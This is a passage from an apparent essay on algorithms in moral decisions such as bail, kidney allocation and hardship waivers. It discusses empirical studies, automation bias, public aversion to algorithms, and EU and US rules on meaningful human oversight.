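| Defendant | Chance of missing court | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
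|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Jail | Jail |
| B | 50% | Release | Release |
| C | 40% | Release | Release |
| D | 30% | Release | Jail |
| E | 20% | Release | Jail |
| F | 10% | Release | Release |

Whether D and E go home depends on which judge is working that day. The judges may honestly disagree about how much risk to accept, which Shiffrin would probably not consider seriously unfair. But the strict judge also jails D while releasing B, who is more likely to miss court, and no view about acceptable risk can justify both decisions. On average, the people she releases will miss 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1 court date between them. If she had jailed A, B and C instead, the total would have averaged 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, with the same number of people in jail.

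### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2017 working paper published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues looked for mistakes like the strict judge's in real bail decisions. They had records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges in bail hearings to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. They call failure to appear "crime" for convenience, which makes the paper's main results easy to misread.

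Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program to estimate each defendant's risk of failing to appear in court from facts such as the current charge and previous record. It used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds together many small sorting procedures, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They then tested it on defendants whose records they had kept out of the training. The program predicted that, among the 1 per cent it rated riskiest, 62.6 per cent would fail to appear. Judges had released 48.5 per cent of this group, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear.

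A fair comparison is difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge may have jailed a man because he said in court that he was leaving the country. If the records omit that statement, a released defendant who looks the same on paper is a poor guide to what the jailed man would have done.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Different judges see similar defendants because cases are assigned largely by who is on duty. A strict judge jails some people whom a lenient judge would have released, and the outcomes of released people are known. If judges ranked defendants by risk, strict judges would start with the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges release. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have drawn all the additional people they jailed from the riskiest 12 per cent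 of defendants, but only a third came from that group. Compared with the most lenient fifth, stricter judges raised the jailing rate by 13 percentage points and reduced failures to appear by 18.7 per cent. Jailing defendants in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction while raising the jailing rate by 6.3 points.

They also simulated a policy of making every release decision by predicted risk. They had no outcomes for people whom judges had jailed, so they filled these in from released defendants with similar records. They estimated that the policy could reduce failures to appear by about 25 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce the number in jail by about 42 per cent without more failures to appear. It could do either while also lowering the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail.

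The estimates depend on the assumption that jailed people would have behaved like released people with similar records. Kleinberg and colleagues found broadly similar results under much more pessimistic assumptions, but the comparison between judges is better evidence because it requires fewer assumptions. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) explain in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* that missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether an algorithm discriminates.

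Kleinberg and colleagues also tested whether judges benefit from seeing things in court that the records leave out. They trained another program to predict the judges' own decisions, then released defendants in order of their predicted likelihood of being released by a judge. This program did much better than the judges, so whatever led judges to depart from their usual pattern misled them more often than it helped. A defendant's appearance may be part of the explanation. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, found that an algorithm given only a defendant's mug shot could account for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' jailing decisions.

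Later work suggests that the problem affects some judges more than others. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Because this is a minimum, it does not show that the others predict well. A good result for one program also does not show that the products courts buy are accurate. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts have consulted about more than a million defendants, predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

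### What the bail study leaves to moral judgment

Kleinberg and colleagues said that courts would surely use algorithms as aids in bail decisions, and did not propose that algorithms should make those decisions. Their results show why better prediction cannot settle who should be in jail. Suppose judges jail 200 of every 1,000 defendants, and 100 of the people they release miss court. If the study's estimates applied, a city using the algorithm could still jail 200 people and reduce missed court dates to about 75, or keep missed dates at 100 and jail only about 116 people. Choosing to jail 200 would mean jailing about 84 more people to prevent about 25 missed court dates, or more than three people for each date.

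Whether that is worth it is a hard moral question because the law presumes all these people innocent. Dhami and van den Brink (2022), in *A Multi-disciplinary and Comparative Approach to Evaluating Pre-trial Detention Decisions*, say that courts must weigh the consequences of detention for defendants against public safety and the course of the proceedings. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the trade-off depends on "society's preference".

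Choosing what the program should predict is a moral decision in bail, as it was for the housing office. The program trained on failures to appear in court also reduced violent crime in the simulation, but Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that one trained to predict murder, rape and robbery could cut those crimes by 57.3 per cent without jailing more people. A city that used the second program would be putting the prevention of violence ahead of attendance at court. Most people would probably support that, although judges had no such instruction under New York law at the time.

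Some of the releases that the study counts as mistakes may also have been acts of mercy. A judge might knowingly release a risky defendant whose children would otherwise have nobody to look after them. Kleinberg and colleagues found that concern about racial equality or particular crimes could not explain the judges' choices. Concern for defendants' families could explain some of them, although New York judges were not supposed to act on it. The study therefore gives a good reason to let an algorithm estimate risk, but a much weaker one to let it decide who goes to jail.

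### Moving deliberation to the choice of a rule

If an algorithm decides, people may still deliberate about the rule it applies. This is the best reply to the worry that automation reduces moral deliberation. A judge with a full list of bail hearings has a few minutes for each one, while a legislature choosing an acceptable level of risk could take a year, hear from defendants and victims, and publish its reasons. The algorithm would then apply that level to everyone in the same way. Even Shiffrin prefers rules where officials have abused their discretion.

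An ordinary rulebook would also move deliberation in this way, but an algorithm can apply a more detailed rule than any official could remember. Freedman and colleagues worked out how the public might help write such a rule for a kidney exchange.

The researchers began by asking 100 people, recruited online, to name four patient characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was the most common suggestion to consider, with 80 mentions, though the researchers had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, had 53, and other aspects of health had 44. Having dependants came next with only 18, so the researchers kept the top three characteristics and gave each one two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health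 problem or skin cancer in remission.

These values combine into eight imaginary patients, who make 28 pairs. Another 289 people considered every pair and chose who should receive a kidney. Freedman and colleagues turned the 8,092 answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use to rank players from match results. Under this model, if patient *i* has score *p<sub>i</sub>* and patient *j* has score *p<sub>j</sub>*, a randomly chosen participant will prefer *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*/(*p<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>j</sub>*). The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that 1/1.236, or about 81 per cent, of people would choose the healthy patient.

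The program uses the scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number. It never gives up two transplants to save one favoured patient, because Freedman and colleagues had not asked anyone whether that would be right.

They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62 per cent of patients found a match with or without the scores. But using the scores to break ties matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones, who were 70, drank heavily and had had cancer. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that were already hard to match, such as those where the patient had blood type O.

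The order of the scores mattered much more than their size. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with numbers between 0.993 and 1, keeping the same order, the matches hardly changed. This supports the reply, because the public would not have to agree on exactly how much more a younger patient's claim should count.

The survey, however, was a poor substitute for public deliberation. Participants took seven minutes on average, which leaves at most 15 seconds for each pair. They did not discuss their choices, give reasons or hear from patients, and they may not have known what cancer in remission means for someone's chances. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange, and say that patients, donors, doctors and policymakers would all need to take part. The reply fails unless the public thinks carefully about the rule, and their work shows only that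 a hospital could build a publicly chosen rule into the software.

### A patient whose situation nobody foresaw

Even careful public deliberation can miss something. For example, a 70-year-old woman might be tied for a place with a 30-year-old man who drank heavily before his diagnosis. She rarely drinks and is otherwise healthy, and her kidneys failed because a hospital gave her the wrong drug. Her score would be 0.070 and his 0.103, so the program would choose him.

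The model predicts from these scores that about 40 per cent of people who didn't know about the hospital's mistake would have preferred her. More than half might well have chosen her if they had known, because the hospital seems to owe her something. But the program has no place to record the cause of a patient's illness. None of the characteristics that Freedman and colleagues list from their survey covers medical mistakes, and people had no chance to consider the one in her case.

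A doctor reading her file might have noticed her claim, though he might also have missed it or kept quiet to protect the hospital. Leaving the decision to people would have made it possible, but not certain, that someone would consider her claim. Once the program is running, the people who could have done so no longer look at individual patients.

The people who wrote the rule could correct it later. Awad and colleagues describe a cycle in which people state a principle, test how an algorithm based on it treats different groups, and revise the principle if the results seem wrong. This would work well for problems such as bias against poorer patients, which affects enough people to show up in the statistics. One woman's unusual history would not show up there, and correcting the rule after her death would help only later patients.

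So the reply works best where people can list most of the morally relevant facts in advance. Freedman and colleagues say that their method suits limited areas where it is clear which features matter. Breaking ties between kidney patients may be one such area. The relevant facts about hardship are harder to list, because people get into debt for many reasons. A kidney exchange could let doctors submit an unlisted claim before the program ran. This would restore some attention to individual patients, but also some of the favouritism that a fixed rule was meant to prevent, since some patients have more persuasive doctors.

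### What people object to

Many people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions, even before considering how well the machines perform. In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels describe a study by Bigman and Gray (2018), which found that people considered it more permissible for a human than for an algorithm to make a moral decision. But the study did not show whether people object more to algorithms making decisions with more moral content.

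Dietvorst and Bartels tested this and looked for the reason. They suspected that people expect algorithms to maximise, that is, to choose whatever does best on a measure fixed in advance, whatever else is at stake. In one experiment, about 700 people each considered one of seven decisions by a health insurer and said how likely they would be to switch companies if an algorithm took over that decision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 1.81 for choosing who would see advertisements and 3.38 for deciding whether to cover a prescribed medicine. People objected more to an algorithm making decisions for which they found maximising less acceptable.

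Poor performance does not fully explain the objection. In two further experiments, Dietvorst and Bartels told people that a person and an algorithm were equally accurate at choices ranging from who should get shop coupons to who should be rescued first from a flood. Even so, the more people saw a choice as a moral one, the more strongly they preferred the person.

In the last experiment, about 1,600 people read that a new employee or an algorithm would decide which medicines the insurer covered. Half also read that the new decision-maker would be trained to maximise measurable outcomes. The table shows their average likelihood of switching insurers, on the same scale, excluding people who failed a comprehension check.

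| Who decides | No training mentioned | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

People became less tolerant of the employee when they learned she would maximise, and the gap between her and the algorithm fell from 0.81 to 0.42. About half of the extra objection to the algorithm therefore seems to be an objection to maximising, which people can do too. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest the rest may remain because people expect even a trained employee to consider other things, such as moral rules. The setting probably mattered as well, since customers may suspect that an insurer really wants to maximise profit.

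In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) studied a more limited role for AI, in which it checked whether a company was keeping to existing ethical standards, such as a ban on forced labour, but did not decide what was right. In four experiments, people rated companies more highly when an AI did the checking than when a person did. For a bank, the average rating was 5.24 with an AI and 4.21 with a person on a seven-point scale, and people also thought the AI less likely to have ulterior motives.

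This may reflect distrust of the human checker rather than trust in AI with morality, because the descriptions mentioned that breaking the standards could be profitable. Nyilasy and colleagues expected the AI's advantage to disappear if people learned that the checker, human or AI, had previously put profit before ethics. It did not, so suspicion about motives may be only part of the explanation.

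Their final experiment compared the two roles directly. People used a slider from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that an AI would lead to more ethical outcomes than a human. The average was 46.9 for applying existing standards and 34.5 for deciding what the standards should be. People minded the AI less in the limited role, but both averages favored humans. This roughly matches the distinction between applying a rule and interpreting a standard, and suggests that many people already make that distinction.

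### Whether aversion is a reason or a fact to manage

Some aversion to algorithms rests on factual mistakes. Bonnefon and colleagues report that a representative sample of Germans thought human experts were wrong 20 to 30 per cent of the time when predicting whether someone would default on a loan or reoffend, but wanted machines to be wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. The experts' true error rate is probably higher than the respondents thought. In the United States, the median driver believed they were in the top quarter of drivers. If someone rejects an algorithm because she overestimates people, the right response is to give her a more accurate comparison.

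The objection to maximising does not depend on such a mistake. Someone can know exactly how accurate an insurer's algorithm is and still think that a patient's medicine should not depend on a calculation of costs and benefits. Many moral philosophers have argued for this view. An insurer should answer the argument or change how it decides. The number of customers who agree doesn't show whether the argument is right.

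That number may still matter because people who have to live under a rule have some claim to a say in it, even when they cannot defend their view well. Bonnefon and colleagues favour comparing how far experts agree among themselves with how far the public does. If experts agree and the public is divided, policymakers should probably follow the experts and explain why. If experts reasonably disagree and the public agrees, policymakers might follow the public, once researchers have checked that its view does not come from prejudice. This is sensible for a question such as how self-driving cars should distribute risk, but it is less clear who the experts are on what a hospital owes a patient it has harmed.

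It also matters whose aversion policymakers count. Bonnefon and colleagues cite growing evidence that groups who expect human decision-makers to be biased against them are among the least opposed to algorithms. If a city kept all bail decisions with judges because most residents preferred it, defendants with good reason to fear those judges might lose an alternative they wanted. They could be wrong about the algorithm, though, and their preference would be informed only if they had seen how it treated people like them.

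Companies have an interest in treating aversion only as something to manage. Nyilasy and colleagues advise managers that they may be able to reverse it by using AI alongside people to check compliance. That is reasonable if the AI applies standards that people have already settled. But an insurer could also describe its decisions about medicines as compliance with a coverage policy, while the algorithm worked out what the policy meant for each patient. Customers might then stop objecting, even though the insurer still made the decisions in the way they had objected to.

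## Keeping officials' judgment real when a system recommends

An office that does not fully trust either its officials or its algorithm can have the algorithm recommend a decision and an official approve it. The algorithm applies one policy to everyone, and the official can notice a tenant whose situation nobody foresaw. This is a form of human oversight, in which a person has the job of checking, correcting or stopping a system's decisions. The arrangement preserves moral deliberation only if the official thinks about the tenant before approving the recommendation.

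Suppose the housing official's screen shows our tenant's arrears, his new salary, the words "no dependants" and a recommendation to refuse. His letter, two clicks away, mentions his mother. If the official reads the letter but assumes that the system must be right, she shows automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output when available evidence shows it to be wrong. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found this tendency in a simulated flight task in 1999. Some people with a mostly reliable computer aid followed its wrong instructions when accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it. People with the aid also missed more of the events it failed to flag than people who had only the gauges.

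Like those gauges, the tenant's letter shows that the screen is wrong, in this case about his dependants. Nothing in the file can show in the same way that repayment would be "unreasonable". If the official accepts a doubtful verdict on that question, she may have deferred to the system or thought about it and agreed. If the verdict is correct, following it without thinking is not automation bias, but the system's output has still replaced her reasoning. An experiment that counts mistakes can therefore miss the loss that worries someone who accepts Shiffrin's argument.

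### How a recommendation changes the question

An official whose file has no recommendation has to ask what is right for the tenant. Once the system recommends a decision, she can instead ask whether she has grounds to depart from it, and it is easy to answer no. She can agree with one click, but if she disagrees, she may have to write a reason, explain herself to a manager and take the blame if the tenant never pays.

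To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the official rates hardship from 0 to 100 and, without a recommendation, waives the debt at 50 or more. She overrides a recommended refusal only if she rates the hardship above 70, and a recommended waiver only if she rates it below 30. If 40 of every 100 tenants fall between 30 and 70, the system's recommendation decides those 40 cases, even though she has read every file and formed a view of every tenant. She rates our tenant at 60, so she would have waived his debt if the system had made no recommendation.

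The new question can also be too narrow. Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges a risk score to help them decide whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail to go home before trial. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that such a score predicts what a defendant will do if the judge does not intervene, but not what difference bail would make. Some defendants would stay out of trouble, or get into it, with or without bail. Bail would prevent some new offences but could also cause some, perhaps because a defendant loses his job after a few days in jail. A judge who asks only whether she has grounds to depart from a high score may never consider whether bail would help.

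In management theory, a subordinate's "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions she carries out without scrutiny. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies the term to AI agents that pass tasks to one another, but it also fits the housing official. If the system's recommendations usually look sensible, she will probably follow more of them without scrutiny each month, and she may not notice the change.

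Officials are sometimes right to give a recommendation some weight. A new official has reason to distrust her first impressions, and a legislature may want judges to start from its view of how much risk the public should bear. Kentucky's legislature seems to have wanted this when it changed the state's bail law in 2011.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Within a day of an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee described the case to a judge, usually by telephone. The employee also reported whether a checklist rated the defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again as low, moderate or high. The judge then set bail within a few minutes. From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended that judges require no money from defendants at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The checklist stayed the same, so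 judges learned nothing new about any defendant from the recommendation.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used the change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. It covered about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, and used high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, to account for other changes over the period. Relative to this group, low- and moderate-risk defendants became 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to be released without paying, an increase of about half. Comparing defendants just above and just below the high-risk cut-off gave a similar result.

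Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from some of the blame if a release went badly. In the model, a judge compares the expected harm to herself from each choice. Say she thinks a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of getting into trouble if she releases him, and that trouble would harm her reputation by 10 points. The expected harm from release is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the expected harm from requiring money is 1.5, she requires it. With the recommendation, she can tell critics that she followed the legislature's advice, which might reduce the harm from 10 points to 6. The expected harm from release is then 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so she releases him, although her opinion of him hasn't changed.

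The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit judges who disliked having to give a reason, or who accepted that the legislature had the right to decide how much risk to take. A judge who defers to the legislature on risk may still think carefully about the defendant, while one who wants to avoid giving a reason may not think about him at all.

Judges also often departed from the recommendations. Kentucky recommended release without money for about 90 per cent of defendants, and judges had previously granted it to 32 per cent. A rise of 15 points from there still leaves judges requiring money from about half. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), a study of the same law, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges changed their practice markedly at first and then drifted back towards their old habits. In the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*,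 Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac report that many judges in Kentucky and Virginia ignored the recommendations that came with risk scores, which both states had introduced to reduce the number of people behind bars.

Ignoring a score can be a sign of deliberation. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges who were given risk scores for sentencing tended to be more lenient toward young offenders than the scores implied. Youth makes reoffending more likely, but it is also a traditional reason for mercy, so these judges were probably still asking what the offender deserved. But selective overriding can also be unfair. Albright found that Black defendants gained less from Kentucky's recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow it.

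### Trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Every Kentucky judge in Albright's data received the risk level, so the study cannot show how they would have decided without it. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues describe what they believe was the first randomized trial of a risk score in real bail decisions. It ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff used the Public Safety Assessment, which rates defendants from their age and criminal record. In even-numbered cases, they gave the judge a printout with the ratings and a recommendation for cash bail or a "signature bond", a signed promise to return to court. Judges saw no printout in odd-numbered cases. In every case the judge had a police officer's account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job and family.

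*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each of the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendation, including recommendations that the judge had not seen. It found that the printout changed decisions in both directions. The changes cancelled out, so over the first 12 months the judge chose a signature bond for 705 of the 943 defendants without a printout and for 705 of the 948 with one.

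| The tool recommended | Judge decided otherwise, without the printout | Judge decided otherwise, with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (56.7%) | 162 of 335 (48.4%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Either | 284 of 943 (30.1%) | 232 of 948 (24.5%) |

The printout reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But even when the printout recommended cash bail, the judge chose a signature bond for nearly half of these defendants, which suggests that the judge was not simply deferring to the recommendation.

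The judge made errors at about the same rate with and without the tool's recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted it as an error to require cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble without it, or to release someone on a signature who then caused trouble. Following the tool alone would have led to more errors about missed court dates and violent crime than the judge made, mainly because more people who posed no risk would have had to post cash. In the New York bail study, a trained program outperformed judges, but it was much more complex than the Public Safety Assessment.

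The trial is limited because its results depend on a single judge. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) makes this point and uses the trial's data to simulate several judges and examine how differences in their responses could distort the estimated effect. A judge who agreed to take part in an experiment may also have been unusually willing to think about the printouts.

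*Triage Score* reports a similar trial that Imai and colleagues ran in four Utah counties. The conditions for deliberation were worse there because judges worked online from written files, with no hearing and no statement from the defendant or a lawyer. The arresting officer's account was usually a paragraph or two. The trial covered 9,855 cases, and the tool recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of them. The published percentages imply that judges required cash in about 80 per cent of those cases when they had not seen the recommendation, and in about 72 per cent when they had.

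The Utah judges rejected recommendations for release much more often than the Dane County judge did, but that doesn't show they deliberated more. They had less to deliberate about. People can also override a system out of habit as easily as they can follow it, and some of the Utah judges may have been used to requiring cash.

Both trials count against the fear that people simply follow the recommendations they are given. A housing official may be more deferential than a judge, however, since she has a manager and a backlog, and nobody will appeal to a higher court over 1,400 euros. The trials also recorded only what judges decided, not what they considered. The change of 5.6 points might have come from judges who reconsidered a case after reading the printout, or from judges who relied on it instead of thinking the case through.

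### Blame without control

If the official approves a bad recommendation, people will probably blame her for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares someone in this position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a system fails, although she had little control over how it behaved. This protects the technology rather than the person operating it.

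One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Cooling water stopped flowing while workers were trying to clear a clogged pipe, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and water drained away. The control room had no gauge that showed the cooling water directly, so the operators inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. A newspaper headline two weeks later blamed the accident "Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made the wrong choice, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the plant running.

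The 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona is a less clear case. The car had a safety driver to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had asked one person to stay alert for hours in a car that rarely needed her to intervene, and people are known to be bad at this.

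The housing official could end up in a similar position. Suppose she approves 90 recommendations a day and the summary of our tenant's file leaves out his mother. If a newspaper takes up his case, the office can blame the official who signed the refusal. An office that is anxious to avoid a responsibility gap may hold the wrong person responsible.

Having someone approve each decision might still help if it made her feel responsible and so take more care. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how much choice people need to feel responsible. They had 274 volunteers watch videos from a simulated delivery drone that got into difficulty ten times. Each time, the volunteers had up to seven seconds to choose an action. There were six, but for most volunteers a simulated AI system greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one, depending on the group. In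 the last video, every action led to a crash.

Volunteers with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, but they did not hold the system's developer any more responsible. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but people did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because rejecting them would not have saved the drone.

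The participants were inexperienced and had nothing at stake, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. Even so, the study gives a reason not to treat an official's sense of responsibility as evidence that she has control. A screen with "approve" and "override" buttons may be enough to make her feel answerable for a refusal she had no time to examine. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. Because people in their experiment made better decisions only when they had no real choice left, the researchers also question whether the law should require human oversight in such cases.

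Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, is more critical of oversight rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 policies that prescribe such oversight and found that they assume people can do it, though he thinks the evidence suggests they cannot. He argues that the policies do further harm by making faulty algorithms look legitimate. An agency can answer criticism by saying that a person checks every decision, which lets both the agency and the vendor escape accountability. Part of the problem is workload. Green told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the people who check algorithms' decisions have many cases to review on tight schedules, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

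The judge in Dane County corrected some of the tool's errors, which makes the county a partial exception to Green's claim that people cannot oversee these tools. But the recommendations did not make the judge more accurate, and a county would not have learned this by asking only whether a person was checking them.

Green would replace this kind of oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before an agency used an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the planned human checks work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Before buying the system, the housing office would have to test whether its officials catch the system's mistakes, instead of asking afterwards why an official missed the tenant's mother. A small office would find public approval harder to arrange, and residents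 could approve a bad system if they relied on the office's own tests.

### What the law asks of the person

Laws on automated decisions often require a person to take part, but they differ in how much that person must do. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

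Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, an office can't avoid Article 22 by paying somebody to click "approve", although a literal reading of the word "solely" would allow it. The human involvement must be meaningful, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. An office that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore needs real judgment from its officials, while one that relies on an exception can automate the decision and, where required, make a person available afterwards.

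The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time. The judges worried that applicants would otherwise lack protection, because the lender usually cannot explain the score and the agency could say it had decided nothing.

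Under the SCHUFA ruling, how much a score influences a decision matters more than whether an official signs it. If an outside company supplied the housing office's scores and officials followed nearly all of them, a tenant could argue that the company's scoring was the real decision. It is uncertain whether he would win, because the Court set no percentage for "strongly" and the case concerned credit. But the ruling gives an office a legal reason to find out how often its officials depart from the scores.

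Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions are meant to make real judgment possible, but they do not require the official to form her own view of each tenant before she approves a refusal.

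Article 14 also does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, credit and access to essential public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A trained predictor for hardship waivers might well fall under the earlier date. The Act probably would not cover the housing office's scoring formula, because it is not meant for systems that only carry out rules people have written.

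In September 2026 California adopted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. Such a law requires a person to take part, but whether that person must exercise judgment depends on what counts as AI deciding alone. If a manager's signature is enough, an employer could comply by having her sign a list of names each Friday. A worker would be better protected if the employer had to show what the manager looked at besides the system's output.

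### Signs that the review is only nominal

A rule that officials must exercise real judgment is hard to enforce unless someone can tell whether they did. An official's own account is weak evidence, because a person who follows recommendations may sincerely believe she would have reached the same conclusions herself. Her working records are more useful, although each kind is easy to misread.

The time an official spends on each file limits how much she can have considered. If she approves 90 recommendations in six hours, she spends an average of four minutes on each. If reading the letter and the ledger takes six minutes, she cannot have read them all. Management theorists call the number of people one manager can supervise the "span of control", and Tomašev and colleagues say organisations need to work out how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue. Longer times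 are weaker evidence that she read the files, since she may have left one open while doing something else. A careful official will also decide easy waivers quickly. Comparing files is more informative, because someone who reads the letters should take longer when a tenant's letter contradicts the summary.

The override rate, the share of recommendations that an official rejects, is the easiest figure for managers to collect, but it doesn't show whether officials are catching the system's mistakes. Suppose the system is wrong in 5 of every 100 files, and two officials each override it in 5 of every 100. One finds all the mistakes, while the other picks files at random to look independent and on average catches one mistake in 20. A low rate may mean that the system is good, and a high one may mean that officials are following old habits, as perhaps they were in Utah. A target for overrides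 would do more harm than good, because officials could meet it without reading the files.

An office can get a better comparison by using Dane County's method: hide the recommendation in a random share of files, let officials decide those unaided, and calculate how often they disagree with it. If officials disagree with hidden recommendations in 30 per cent of files but with visible ones in only 3 per cent, they are following the recommendation in most of the cases they would otherwise have decided differently. That could be an improvement if the system is usually right, so someone has to review a sample of those cases to judge whether the tenants were treated better or worse.

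An official's written reasons can also show whether she thought about the tenant. If every refusal repeats the system's wording, she has probably added nothing, though she may have thought carefully and used standard phrases to save time. A reader should look for facts that were not in the summary. A refusal that mentions the tenant's mother and explains why he could repay the debt and still support her shows that someone read his letter. This test is becoming less reliable because a language model can read the letter and draft a personal-sounding reason for the official to sign. The office would then have to check what she changed in the draft, or ask her about the case without the file in front of her.

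An office can also test its officials by planting files with recommendations it knows to be wrong, such as a refusal based on "no dependants" when the letter describes a mother at home, and counting how many of these errors they catch. It should tell officials that such files exist, and use invented tenants so that no real person receives a mistaken refusal. One or two files would show little, because a careless official could catch the errors by luck. Officials may also learn to look for contradictions between the letter and the screen, which is useful but is not the same as thinking about hardship.

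A harder test would pair an accurate summary with an unfair recommendation, such as refusing a tenant who could repay only by leaving his flat unheated all winter. This comes closer to testing moral judgment, but someone in the office must first decide that the refusal would be unfair, and reasonable officials may disagree about less extreme cases. The test would therefore identify an official who approves an obvious cruelty, but it could not assess her judgment in close cases, which need the most deliberation.

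## What happens to people's judgment when they consult or instruct AI

A housing office can plant false recommendations to test whether its officials still think about each file. Nobody runs such tests on people who choose to use AI at home or for work. Suppose the tenant's sister earns more than he does and has stopped sending money to their mother. She could ask a friend or a chatbot whether she is being selfish.

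Asking a chatbot about a quarrel might change a person's verdict. She might become sure she was right and not call her brother, though she otherwise would have. If she tells an AI agent to act for her, she might feel less responsible for what it does. If she asks a chatbot about every quarrel for ten years, she might get worse at judging quarrels. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a person can change her mind without losing any ability, and can feel blameless for something she knows is wrong.

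### Advice that changes a verdict

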